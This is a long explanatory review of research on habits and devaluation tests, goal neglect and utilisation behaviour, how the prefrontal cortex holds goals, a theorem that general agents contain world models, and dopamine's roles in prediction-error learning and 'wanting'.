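Psychologists have found it hard to create habits in people in the laboratory. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to succeed with a task much like the rat's. Participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. People with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing. But in 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to induce habits, including two with a very similar task. Two later groups also failed to reproduce the effect of extra training.

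Those two groups noticed that most of their participants hadn't adjusted their pressing after devaluation, even with only one day of training. They suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that two more days of training make little difference. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose instead that many participants still wanted the snack. Eating your fill of a snack doesn't stop you from wanting some for later, and the participants knew they wouldn't have to eat what they earned during the test.

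To make the devaluation stronger, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had 107 students earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. After training, they told the students that one of the pictures would now lose them money. A statistical analysis classified 71 students as clearly adjusting their pressing and 36 as adjusting it less. Of the 55 students trained for one day, 31 clearly adjusted, compared with 40 of the 52 trained for three days. If anything, extra training seemed to make people less habitual.

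The students who found the devalued picture less unpleasant tended to adjust less, with a correlation of 0.32. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from the two earlier groups, they found weaker correlations, of 0.20 and 0.28, between how much the snack had lost its appeal and how much people adjusted. These correlations are modest, so weak devaluation may explain only some of the apparent habits. The researchers also didn't include a group that ate snacks, so the difference from the earlier results could be due to using money or to giving explicit instructions.

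The way researchers classify participants adds to the problem. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that some students in the "insensitive" group never pressed for the devalued picture during the test. The analysis was based on how much their pressing changed, and these students had pressed so rarely during training that even stopping completely was a small change.

Contingency degradation hasn't been more successful. In Molinero and colleagues' first experiment, 50 students could press a key once per second to earn points. During training, pressing earned a reward 60 per cent of the time and not pressing never did, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, not pressing earned a reward 90 per cent of the time, so ΔP was −0.3. The students had practised one response for 6 two-minute blocks and another for 24. In the test, pressing fell from 88 to 36 per cent of seconds for the less practised response and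 from 90 to 38 per cent for the more practised one. Two more experiments also found no effect of extra practice. Even if some students had kept pressing, this would have been weak evidence of habit, because someone who presses every second never finds out that not pressing earns rewards more often.

One explanation for these failures is that people form habits but can override them when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues that supports this. Participants learned which response to make to each of four stimuli, and then the experimenters changed the correct response for two of them. People with four days of practice made the old response more often than people with one session, but only when they had very little time to respond. These errors are fairly convincing evidence of habit because the participants were trying to make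 the new response.

In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about slower tasks. They scanned the brains of 199 people who learned to swipe left or right for gold and silver coins, one of which later lost its value. Some people then swiped almost entirely for the valuable coin, while others swiped about equally for both. In the first 108 healthy participants, activity in part of the left posterior putamen during training predicted which way a person would later behave with 63 per cent accuracy, against about 50 per cent by guessing. The posterior putamen is the human counterpart of the rat's dorsolateral striatum. The prediction also worked better than chance in new healthy participants and in psychiatric patients.

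Weak devaluation is a less likely explanation because Johri and colleagues excluded people who didn't prefer the valuable coin when choosing directly between the two. But participants who knew which swipe earned which coin were more likely to act in a goal-directed way. Someone who wanted the valuable coin but couldn't remember how to get it might also swipe equally in both directions, and would then fail the belief criterion without having a habit.

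### Does failing the test mean having no goal?

If a person keeps working for a snack they no longer want to eat, they may have a different goal, such as doing well in the experiment or avoiding the boredom of sitting still. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues mention smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted but kept working for cigarettes, presumably because they knew they would want them later. Eder and colleagues describe a similar result with lemonade. When researchers made it taste bad, a cue associated with it stopped encouraging people to work for it, but only if they had to drink it immediately afterwards.

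A devaluation test therefore shows, at most, that behaviour doesn't depend on how much the agent now wants a particular outcome. The test also assumes that an agent stops pursuing an outcome when the outcome stops being attractive. A Radio Man who hated the noise but kept finding new ways to turn on radios would fail the test, though he would clearly be pursuing an outcome.

Turner and Balleine (2023) point out in *Stimulus control of habits* that an animal may fail to respond to devaluation just because it is confused. To look for positive evidence of habit, they trained 20 rats with two levers that earned the same sugar pellets. One combination of sound and light signaled that the left lever would deliver pellets, and another signaled that the right lever would. The experimenters then devalued the pellets for half the rats by making those rats ill after they ate them. In the unrewarded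 test, these rats pressed about as much as the others and mostly chose the correct lever for each signal, so they weren't confused. When the levers delivered pellets again, these rats pressed less than the others, which confirmed that the devaluation had worked.

In a second experiment, Turner and Balleine made one of the signals unreliable, so that pressing its lever produced pellets during only half of the signal's presentations. After devaluation, the rats pressed less during the unreliable signal but not during the reliable one. Weak devaluation can't easily explain this difference, because both levers produced the same pellets. A general goal such as keeping busy can't easily explain it either, because the rats could have pursued that goal equally well with either lever. The better explanation is that, within the same session, the rats pressed the unreliable signal's lever to get pellets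 and the other lever out of habit.

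## How does a brain hold a goal so that it steers action?

Turner and Balleine's rats had learned that the pellets were bad, but this knowledge reduced their pressing during only one of the two signals. People can also know what they should be doing and fail to do it. In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) used the term "goal neglect" for cases where a person disregards a task requirement they have understood and remembered. The requirement seems to slip their mind. Neurologists had already seen this in patients with frontal lobe damage, and Duncan and colleagues also found it in some healthy people.

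*Binet's Error* describes a test for goal neglect in which pairs of letters and digits appear in quick succession. The participant must read out the letters on the right, ignore the digits, and switch sides when a certain cue appears. Someone with goal neglect may keep reading from the same side after the cue, even though they can repeat the rule correctly before and after the test.

Duncan and colleagues found that goal neglect tends to appear when a task is new, when people get little feedback on their errors, and when they must meet several requirements at once. Under these conditions, it was extremely common in people with frontal damage and closely linked to general intelligence in others. *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* summarises a later explanation, in which a person has to turn instructions into goals within a "task model" with limited capacity.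 As the instructions become more complex, their parts compete for space and some are lost.

While a person is neglecting a rule, it isn't a goal for them, because it isn't guiding what they do. So a person can represent a rule well enough to state it without having it as a goal.

### Using an object because it is there

The neurologist Lhermitte described a different failure in *'Utilization behaviour' and its relation to lesions of the frontal lobes* (1983). When he presented everyday objects to patients with frontal damage, they felt compelled to grasp and use them. He suggested that the frontal lobes normally inhibit the parietal lobes, which help to guide movements towards objects, and that frontal damage removes this inhibition, leaving patients dependent on whatever they see or touch.

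When a doctor holds out an object, a patient might reasonably think they are being asked to use it. To avoid this, Shallice, Burgess and colleagues (1989), in *The origins of utilisation behaviour*, gave a patient with frontal damage other tasks to do and didn't draw his attention to the objects nearby. He still picked them up and used them, mostly in the brief gaps between tasks. He did so more often when the task involved listening and speaking than when it involved looking and moving.

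It's less clear that these patients have no goal at all. According to *Utilization Behavior*, they notice no mismatch between their actions and intentions, and say they wanted to do what they did. They may be inventing a reason afterwards, or the object might create a brief urge to use it, in which case their report is true. It would help to know whether a patient who found a pen without ink would look for another pen or just put it down.

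A person's current task can affect how strongly objects trigger actions, even when those actions seem automatic. *A direct effect of perception on action when grasping a cup* describes a patient with a degenerative brain disease who made actions towards a cup when the task was to grasp it but not when the task was to point at it. Turning the cup upside down also weakened the effect.

### How a goal helps the weaker response win

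Miller and Cohen (2001) proposed a theory that could explain both failures. In their theory, the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, keeps a goal active and uses it to bias processing elsewhere in the brain. Their example is the Stroop task, in which a person sees the word GREEN in red ink and has to name the ink colour.

When a person sees the word "green" printed in red ink, the word and the ink start two processes at the same time. One leads from the letters to the answer "green" and the other from the ink to the answer "red". Reading is the stronger process, so without help for the other one, the person would answer "green". But the person has been told to name the ink colour, and activity in the prefrontal cortex that represents this rule strengthens the process that starts from the ink. If it strengthens that process enough, the person answers "red".

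Suppose the word gives "green" 3 units of support and the ink gives "red" 1 unit, and that the goal multiplies the support from the ink:

| State of the goal | Support for "red" | Support for "green" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 1 | 3 | Green |
| Weakly active (× 2) | 2 | 3 | Green |
| Strongly active (× 4) | 4 | 3 | Red |

The same prefrontal signal would help the person say "blue" if the ink were blue, so the prefrontal cortex doesn't need to contain the answer "red". If the goal were to read the word instead, a different prefrontal signal would support reading, and the person would say "green".

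The weakly active goal in the table resembles goal neglect, in which the person still has the rule but it has too little influence to overcome the stronger response. Utilisation behaviour could arise when no goal gives enough support to any action other than using the object. This would fit with Shallice and colleagues' patient, who used objects mostly between tasks, when he had no instruction to follow.

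On this theory, the wrong response can lose to a better-supported one, so the brain may not need a separate mechanism to stop it. *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* discusses a similar proposal, that some people may be worse than others at holding back responses because they have trouble keeping the relevant goal active, rather than because their ability to stop is weak. For example, in a task where people must stop when they see a signal, success may depend partly on recognising quickly that the signal matters.

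### Evidence from brain recordings

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, review several experiments in which the same stimulus produced different brain activity under different goals. In one, monkeys looked at moving coloured dots and judged either the motion or the colour. Their prefrontal neurons responded differently depending on which judgement they had to make. In another, people in a brain scanner imagined using objects to anchor a boat or start a fire. Activity in several parts of the cortex reflected how useful an object was for the current goal, as well as which object it was.

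The biasing theory also predicts that information about a goal appears in the frontal cortex before it affects other areas. Zhang and Yu (2024), in *The representation of abstract goals in working memory*, recorded brain activity in people holding abstract task goals in mind and found that information about the goals appeared first in the frontal cortex and then in areas further back. This supports the theory, although the order alone doesn't prove that the frontal activity caused the later activity.

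Some evidence suggests that the prefrontal cortex represents particular outcomes as well as rules. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain*, people's responses produced pictures of houses or faces. Before each picture appeared, researchers could predict which kind it would be from activity in part of the left prefrontal cortex. The statistical evidence for this region was fairly weak (p = 0.04), and two visual areas at the back of the brain carried the same information. The activity might also have reflected what people expected to see, whether or not they wanted to see it.

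Later work has revised the idea that the brain holds goals mainly in the prefrontal cortex. Duncan describes a "multiple-demand" system across the frontal and parietal cortex that takes part in many kinds of difficult task. *Basis of executive functions in fine-grained architecture* reports nine patches of this system on each side of the brain, some in the temporal lobe. According to *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, activity in the frontal and parietal regions rises as people receive each new instruction, and damage to these regions impairs reasoning about new problems.

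In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, O'Reilly proposes that several circuits linking the frontal cortex and the striatum each represent part of a goal. One represents outcomes that matter to the body or emotions, another represents plans for action, and a third combines these into a measure of how worthwhile the goal is. If he is right, damage could leave a person with a clear idea of what they want but no workable plan, or the reverse. Hunger and thirst also alter activity across much of the brain, so a complete account of goals must include more than a rule in the prefrontal cortex.

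### Goals within goals

Most goals take several steps. Someone who wants tea has to fill the kettle, boil the water and find a cup. While they are filling the kettle, it helps if their goal biases them towards the tap rather than the cup. Duncan suggests that the multiple-demand system divides a complex task into a sequence of simpler parts and concentrates on one at a time.

The person also has to remember the tea, which may depend on a partly separate ability. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarises studies of patients with frontal damage, Parkinson's disease or frontotemporal dementia. On some standard tests, such as sorting cards by a changing rule, the patients did no worse than healthy people once researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. But they still did worse on multitasking tests,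 which required them to keep a higher goal in mind while working on sub-goals.

An agent also needs a reason to pursue a step that isn't worthwhile in itself. Molinaro and Collins describe two ways a sub-goal can gain value. The agent may learn from experience that reaching a certain state usually leads to success, or it may work this out by planning.

However, rewarding progress can go wrong. In an example from Abel and Ho, a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours sets herself the sub-goal of running faster than the day before. Suppose she gives herself one point for each minute she cuts from her predicted marathon time, and that time alternates between 250 and 245 minutes. She gains 5 points every second day, and could do this forever without getting closer to four hours. If she also loses a point for each minute she adds, each cycle earns her 5 − 5 = 0 points.

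In general, giving an agent extra rewards for progress is sure to leave its best behaviour unchanged only if the rewards have a particular form:

extra reward = progress score after − progress score before

With this form, any route that returns to its starting point earns no net reward. The form leaves out discounting, which would multiply the later score by the discount factor. Keramati and Gutkin's reward for reducing the distance to the body's set points has the same form, which is why the direct route is favoured in their theory only with discounting.

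Once people have chosen a goal, they tend to keep it. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that people carefully weigh costs and benefits while choosing a goal, but that once they commit to it, they value things mainly by how much they help them progress towards it. Molinaro and Collins describe an experiment that fits this proposal. Participants had to reach either of two equally distant targets on a grid as quickly as possible. After they planned a route, a disruption moved them closer to the target they had not chosen. Switching targets would then have been quicker, but most people stuck to their original one.

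This looks like a mistake in the grid task, but it may be useful elsewhere. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that stable goals save mental effort, protect the current task from interference, and keep people motivated when there is no immediate reward.

### How a goal decides what counts as a reward

People can apparently make almost anything a reward by adopting it as a goal, whereas in the simple learning rule, the reward that trains the agent comes from outside. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) had people learn from abstract pictures they had never seen. When the researchers made a picture the goal, it could replace an ordinary reward in learning, and it produced reward-like signals in brain circuits that use dopamine.

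In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, Molinaro and Collins studied how well this works. Students had to learn which of three keys to press for each of six images. In some blocks, a correct press earned "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, they first saw two abstract pictures, one labeled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and a correct press produced the goal picture. The pictures changed on every trial in the first experiment and stayed the same throughout the second.

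| Experiment | Students analysed | Correct with points | Correct with goal pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures on every trial | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| Same pictures throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |

Guessing would have given about 33 per cent, so the students clearly learned from the pictures, though less well than from points. Keeping the pictures the same removed most of the difference, which suggests that remembering a new goal on each trial used up some of the memory they needed for learning.

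The students seem to have had little trouble recognising the goal picture. They pressed another key to "collect" each point or goal picture, and they rarely made mistakes. In the second experiment, they collected goal pictures as accurately as points but still learned slightly less well from the pictures.

Part of the remaining difference may be that the goal pictures were less rewarding than points. On a scale from 1 to 5, students in the second experiment rated getting a goal picture at 3.41 and getting a point at 3.60. In the computer model that best fitted their choices, a goal picture was worth 0.94 of a point on average (95 per cent interval 0.69 to 1.21). That average could easily have been 1, but students for whom the pictures were worth less also tended to do worse with pictures than with points. The students had no real preference between the two pictures at the start, but by the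 end they rated the goal picture 0.65 points higher.

Perhaps the students used the goal picture only to confirm that they had pressed the right key, which they then memorised. Consistent with this, students with better working memory learned faster. McDougle and colleagues' brain scans suggest that the pictures did more than inform people, but the dopamine circuits might have been responding to success in the task rather than to the picture itself. Even so, the goal determined which picture counted as success.

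People usually have to choose the best of several options, so the most rewarding option is also the one that fits their goal. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) separated goals from rewards by also asking people to choose the worst option, which made the most rewarding option the wrong answer. How well an option fitted the goal explained people's choices and brain activity better than how rewarding it was.

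These results are a problem for a simple reward-signal account, in which reward comes first and goals follow from it. A defender could reply that a more basic reward makes the goal worth adopting, such as the course credit that Molinaro and Collins's students were earning. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* acknowledges that the relation may be circular, since people choose goals by their value and their goals affect what they value. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) goes further and proposes that an agent's picture of the world and its sense of what is desirable both develop from its goal.

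### Ways to write a goal

A brain could encode a goal in several ways. It could represent a target state, such as "there is water in the cup". The agent can then check whether it has reached that state, but not how good it is to come close. A reward function instead assigns a number to each experience, so coming close can earn partial credit. But rewards that depend only on the latest state can't express every preference.

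Guy Davidson and colleagues, whose work Abel and Ho discuss, represented goals as programs that produce rewards. For example, if someone invents a game of throwing balls into a bin, a program for it could give one point for each ball that lands in the bin, count only throws from behind a line, and end the game after five throws. The program has to keep track of what has already happened, and the player could reuse its parts in another game. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) suggests that even foolish goals can be valuable because their structure helps people think and plan.

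Abel and Ho borrow two terms from linguistics to separate these questions. The *syntax* of a goal is how the agent expresses it and combines it with other goals. Its *semantics* is what the goal picks out, which they usually take to be a ranking of ways to behave. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" have different syntax but nearly the same semantics. The second may be easier to plan with, because a person can start with one dish to cook instead of thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

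A person can also meet the first goal but not the second, for example by giving up restaurants and living on sandwiches. A devaluation test is good at revealing differences like this because they affect what an agent does. But if two representations always call for the same actions, researchers can distinguish them from behaviour only indirectly, such as from how long the agent takes to plan or what mistakes it makes. Otherwise they would have to look inside the brain, and current recordings are a long way from showing whether a person's goal is more like a target state or a program.

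### What pursuing many goals requires

A brain that can take on new goals needs a way to store them and a model of how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned such a model. They define a world model as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

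The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and then chooses actions. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching a door and then a lever, or choices between such sequences. The agent needn't be perfect, but its chance of achieving each goal must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance:

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The proof also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which state it is in, and that the rules never change. It further assumes that the agent has at least two actions available and can get from any state to any other.

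Under these assumptions, someone could work out the probabilities just by observing what the agent chooses to do under different goals. As a simplified example, imagine we could let a rat choose between getting water from at least 50 of its next 100 presses and getting it from fewer than 50. If it chooses "at least 50", it is behaving as if pressing works about half the time or more. We could then raise the number until it switches. If it switches at around 60, it is behaving as if pressing works about 60 per cent of the time.

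For an outcome with true probability p, the error in the estimate is at most:

√(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence the agent can handle to the required standard. If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.03 when n is 501. So an agent that can handle longer sequences must contain a more accurate model.

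The result doesn't hold for agents that care only about the immediate effects of their next action. Richens and colleagues showed that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything useful about the probabilities. They also tested a version of their method on computer agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models. The average error was roughly proportional to 1/√n, so it roughly halved when the agents could handle sequences four times as long.

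The theorem blurs the contrast between model-based and model-free control. A model-free controller that stores one value for each action can do well at a single goal. But if it could do well at many long sequences of goals, its stored values would have to contain the same information as a model, even if it never used them to plan. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain this information, but doesn't show how the agent uses it.

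It's harder to apply the theorem to animals. A rat can't see everything that matters in its environment, and no one has shown that rats succeed at the required range of goals, although the proof needs only a small selection of those goals. The theorem also takes the agent's goals as given, so it can't explain why a thirsty rat adopts the goal of getting water, or why a person who can recite an instruction may fail to act on it.

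## What does dopamine contribute to learning, wanting and movement?

The reward-like signals in McDougle and colleagues' experiment appeared in brain circuits that use dopamine. Most of the brain's dopamine comes from small groups of neurons in the midbrain. Neurons in the ventral tegmental area send dopamine to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum, through the mesolimbic pathway. Others, in the substantia nigra, supply much of the rest of the striatum. There is good evidence that dopamine helps animals learn what leads to reward, but researchers disagree about exactly what it helps them learn, and about whether it also makes things attractive or speeds up movement.

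### A prediction error at every moment

The simple learning rule for the rat's lever changes a value once per trial, after the reward. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Barto introduced in the 1980s, changes values at every moment by comparing each prediction with the next one:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(present state)

Here δ is the prediction error, r is the reward received on the way to the next state, V is the value of a state, and γ is the discount factor. After each step, the agent adds a fraction of δ to the value of the state it just left.

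Suppose a monkey hears a tone at unpredictable times, and two seconds later gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ be 0.9. Because the monkey can't tell when the next tone will come, we can treat the periods before the tone and after the juice as having a value of 0. The tone's value is also 0 at first, but rises to 1 with learning.

| Moment | Before learning | After learning | After learning, juice withheld |
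|---|---|---|---|
| The tone starts | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| The juice is due | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

As the monkey learns, the error moves from the juice to the tone. The monkey can then use the tone to learn about earlier events. If a lamp starts to come on before the tone, the tone's arrival produces an error of 0.9, so the lamp gains value even though juice never directly follows it. The simple rule can't explain this because it updates values only from the reward at the end of the trial.

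Schultz, Dayan and Montague showed in 1997 that many dopamine neurons behave like δ. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons recorded in the original macaque experiments fired more when a reward came unexpectedly, as in the "before learning" column. Once a cue fully predicted the reward, the neurons responded to the cue and not to the reward. When an expected reward failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate. Other laboratories have since found the same pattern in other species and with other ways of measuring dopamine, though a substantial minority of the neurons in the original experiments didn't fit it.

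### Restoring blocked learning

These recordings show that dopamine neurons fire in the pattern expected of a teaching signal, but not that animals learn from the firing. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested this using an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts sugar solution, and the experimenter then adds a flashing lamp to the tone, the rat learns little about the lamp, even though sugar solution follows it every time. The usual explanation is that the values of the two cues add up to a single prediction. If the reward is worth 1 and the tone already predicts all of it, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the lamp gains no value.

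Steinberg and colleagues used a virus to make rats' dopamine neurons respond to laser light. They then stimulated these neurons for one second whenever sugar solution arrived while the tone and lamp were on together. If this added 0.5 to the error and the learning rate was 0.2, the lamp would gain a value of 0.1 on the first trial. The next day, the researchers turned on the lamp alone three times. The first time, the stimulated rats spent more time waiting where the solution used to arrive than rats whose neurons were insensitive to the laser or rats stimulated between trials. Averaged over all three presentations, the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). In other experiments, stimulating the neurons when an expected reward failed to arrive made rats slower to lose interest in the cue, and some of this effect lasted into the next day.

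The stimulation might have acted as an extra reward instead of an error. Adding 0.5 to r also adds 0.5 to δ, so the equation can't be used to distinguish the two. To check, Steinberg and colleagues stimulated the neurons while rats drank one of two flavours that they liked equally. The rats didn't come to prefer that flavour, which suggests that the stimulation hadn't made the solution more rewarding. The result is also slightly awkward for the prediction-error account, because the flavour was itself a cue and might have been expected to gain value. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which stimulation did create a preference. Monkeys saw one picture before juice and another before juice plus stimulation, and over 20 to 25 repetitions they came to prefer the second picture.

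### Wanting without liking

Dopamine may make animals want rewards without producing the pleasure that rewards bring. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) tested whether pleasure depends on dopamine, using rats that had lost almost all of theirs. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste something sweet, and gape when they taste something disgusting. The depleted rats still showed signs of pleasure at sweetness. From this and a review of earlier work, Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine isn't responsible for the pleasure of rewards or for learning about them. They proposed that it gives rewards incentive salience, the pull that a cue or object exerts on an animal.

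The later paper *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* calls this pull "wanting" and the pleasure "liking", with quotation marks to separate them from the everyday words. It attributes "wanting" to large and robust brain systems that include mesolimbic dopamine, and "liking" to smaller, more fragile systems that don't depend on dopamine. This would explain how someone with an addiction can feel strongly drawn to a drug they no longer enjoy.

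How strongly a cue attracts an animal also depends on the state of the animal's body. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces this idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to motivate. In the 1980s, Toates added that this power depends on the animal's present needs, so the smell of food attracts a hungry animal more than a full one. If Toates was right, a change in the body could change what attracts an animal without any new learning.

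### A disgusting cue that became attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this using a need their rats had never had. When one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the rats received a squirt of salt solution in the mouth, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever was followed by sugar solution, and a third by nothing. The solutions arrived through a tube whatever the rats did. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever.

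After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a shortage of sodium. The next day, they presented the levers without any solutions. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any previous day, although the solution had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour towards the other two levers barely changed. Several days after their sodium levels recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, even though they hadn't tasted the strong solution again.

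A stored value can't explain this. Suppose the salt lever's value is −1 after training and the salt solution is now worth 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the lever's value would rise to −0.6 after one new pairing, then to −0.28, −0.02 and 0.18, so the lever would become attractive only after the fourth pairing, whereas the rats approached it before the first. Presenting the lever without salt wouldn't make it attractive, since that could only raise its value towards 0. Storing different values for different bodily states wouldn't explain the result either, because these rats had never been short of sodium before and so had no value stored for that state.

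A model-based account can reply that the rats had stored which taste the lever predicts and worked out its value afresh:

value of lever = chance of salt × present worth of salt

If the chance of salt is 1, the lever's value changes from −1 to 1 as soon as the body's need changes salt's worth. Two computational models show how this could happen. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a drive that tracks departures from the body's normal balance, much as Keramati and Gutkin's theory does. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* also makes salt's worth depend on the animal's current state.

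The model-based account still has to explain how the rats knew that salt would be good in a state they had never experienced. The thirsty rats described earlier, by contrast, worked for a sugar solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. An innate brain mechanism may make the taste of salt attractive when the body is short of salt. The difference between approaching a cue and working for an outcome may also matter. In Balleine and colleagues' two-action experiment, only the earlier action depended on tasting the solution again.

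Robinson and Berridge's explanation is fairly close to the model-based one. They think the brain recalculates the cue's pull at each encounter by combining what the animal has learned with its present state. If the state only multiplied a stored value, the lever would have stayed repulsive, because a negative value times any positive number is still negative. So both accounts need some memory that the lever predicts salt. The calculation produces an estimate of the outcome's worth in the model-based account and a pull towards the cue in theirs. This pull explains why the rats chewed the lever. Chewing had never brought them salt, so a rat whose only goal was to get salt would have had no reason to do it, but the lever itself seems to have motivated them.

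It is less certain that dopamine caused the change. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge found higher levels of a marker of neural activity in the ventral tegmental area and nucleus accumbens when the rats encountered the salt lever while short of sodium, but this doesn't show that dopamine made them approach it. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite, although the response of dopamine neurons to salt depended on the animal's sodium balance. These results may be compatible, because being attracted to a cue is different from wanting the salt itself. Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019) found a similar distinction in rats in *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*.

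### Surprises that leave value unchanged

If rats can work out that a lever is attractive from what it predicts, they must already have learned what it predicts. The temporal-difference error can't explain this learning, because it measures only how much better or worse things are than expected. If an animal expects a grape drink worth 1 and gets a cherry drink worth 1, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, even though the drink is different.

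Animals do learn from such changes, and dopamine seems to be involved. In *Optogenetic blockade of dopamine transients prevents learning*, Chang, Gardner and colleagues (2017) gave rats an expected reward in an unexpected flavour that they valued no more than the expected one. Suppressing brief bursts of dopamine activity stopped the rats from learning from the change. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers stimulated dopamine neurons in three experiments while rats learned which events went together. The rats linked the cues to the events that followed, whether or not those events were rewarding, but the cues didn't gain value of their own. The rats in Steinberg and colleagues' study may therefore have approached the port because stimulation had linked the lamp to sugar solution, rather than because it had given the lamp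 a value.

Dudhabhate and Costa discuss theories in which dopamine signals errors about many features of an event, including its value. If so, dopamine could teach an animal the kind of model it needs for goal-directed action. Dudhabhate and Costa think the original theory can still account for findings about the identity of rewards if different dopamine neurons train several value functions in parallel. They are more doubtful that it can account for experiments in which dopamine supported learning without any reward.

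Some other apparent exceptions need only a small change to the theory. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine release gradually rises as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects. The ordinary prediction error should stay at 0. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the last few states have values of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the error at each step is 0 (for example, 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0). But if the brain's values rise more steeply near the goal, the errors become positive and grow. Squaring the values, for example, gives errors of about 0.06, 0.07 and 0.09.

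### Learning backwards from rewards

In temporal-difference learning, an animal learns what tends to follow a cue. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that animals instead learn backwards, by registering at each reward which cues came before it. The animal then has to convert this into a forward prediction:

chance of reward after the cue = chance that the cue came before a reward × (rate of rewards ÷ rate of cues)

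Suppose an animal hears 20 tones in an hour and gets 10 rewards, each just after a tone. The proportion of rewards preceded by a tone is 1, and the ratio of rewards to tones is 10 ÷ 20, so the predicted chance that a reward follows a tone is 1 × (10 ÷ 20) = 0.5. In this theory, dopamine controls how much the animal learns about what came before the reward, so it affects learning without being a temporal-difference error.

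The theory makes the unusual prediction that if rewards arrive a tenth as often, each one will change the backward estimate ten times as much. This is because the backward estimate changes only when a reward arrives, while the estimated rates of cues and rewards change continuously. For the conversion to work, all the estimates must cover the same stretch of the past.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested this with thirsty mice. A short tone came before each drop of sugar solution, and the researchers judged that a mouse had learned when it began to lick at the tone. They varied only the gap between one trial and the next:

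| Gap between trials | Average trials to learn | Gap × trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When trials were up to ten minutes apart, mice needed about the same total time to learn, however many rewards they received in that time. Dopamine release followed the same rule. A response to the tone appeared after an average of 36 trials with one-minute gaps and 3.6 trials with ten-minute gaps. The rule did not hold for one-hour gaps, where it predicted learning in 1.3 trials.

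Having fewer trials per day did not by itself speed up learning, since mice that had only six trials a day, one minute apart, learned as slowly as mice that had 50. This comparison matters because mice with longer gaps also had fewer trials per day, which might have kept them thirstier or given them more nights to consolidate each memory. Burke and colleagues also found that learning depended on the time between rewards rather than the time between tones. When only half the tones brought sugar solution, mice needed about 45 rewards to learn instead of 94.

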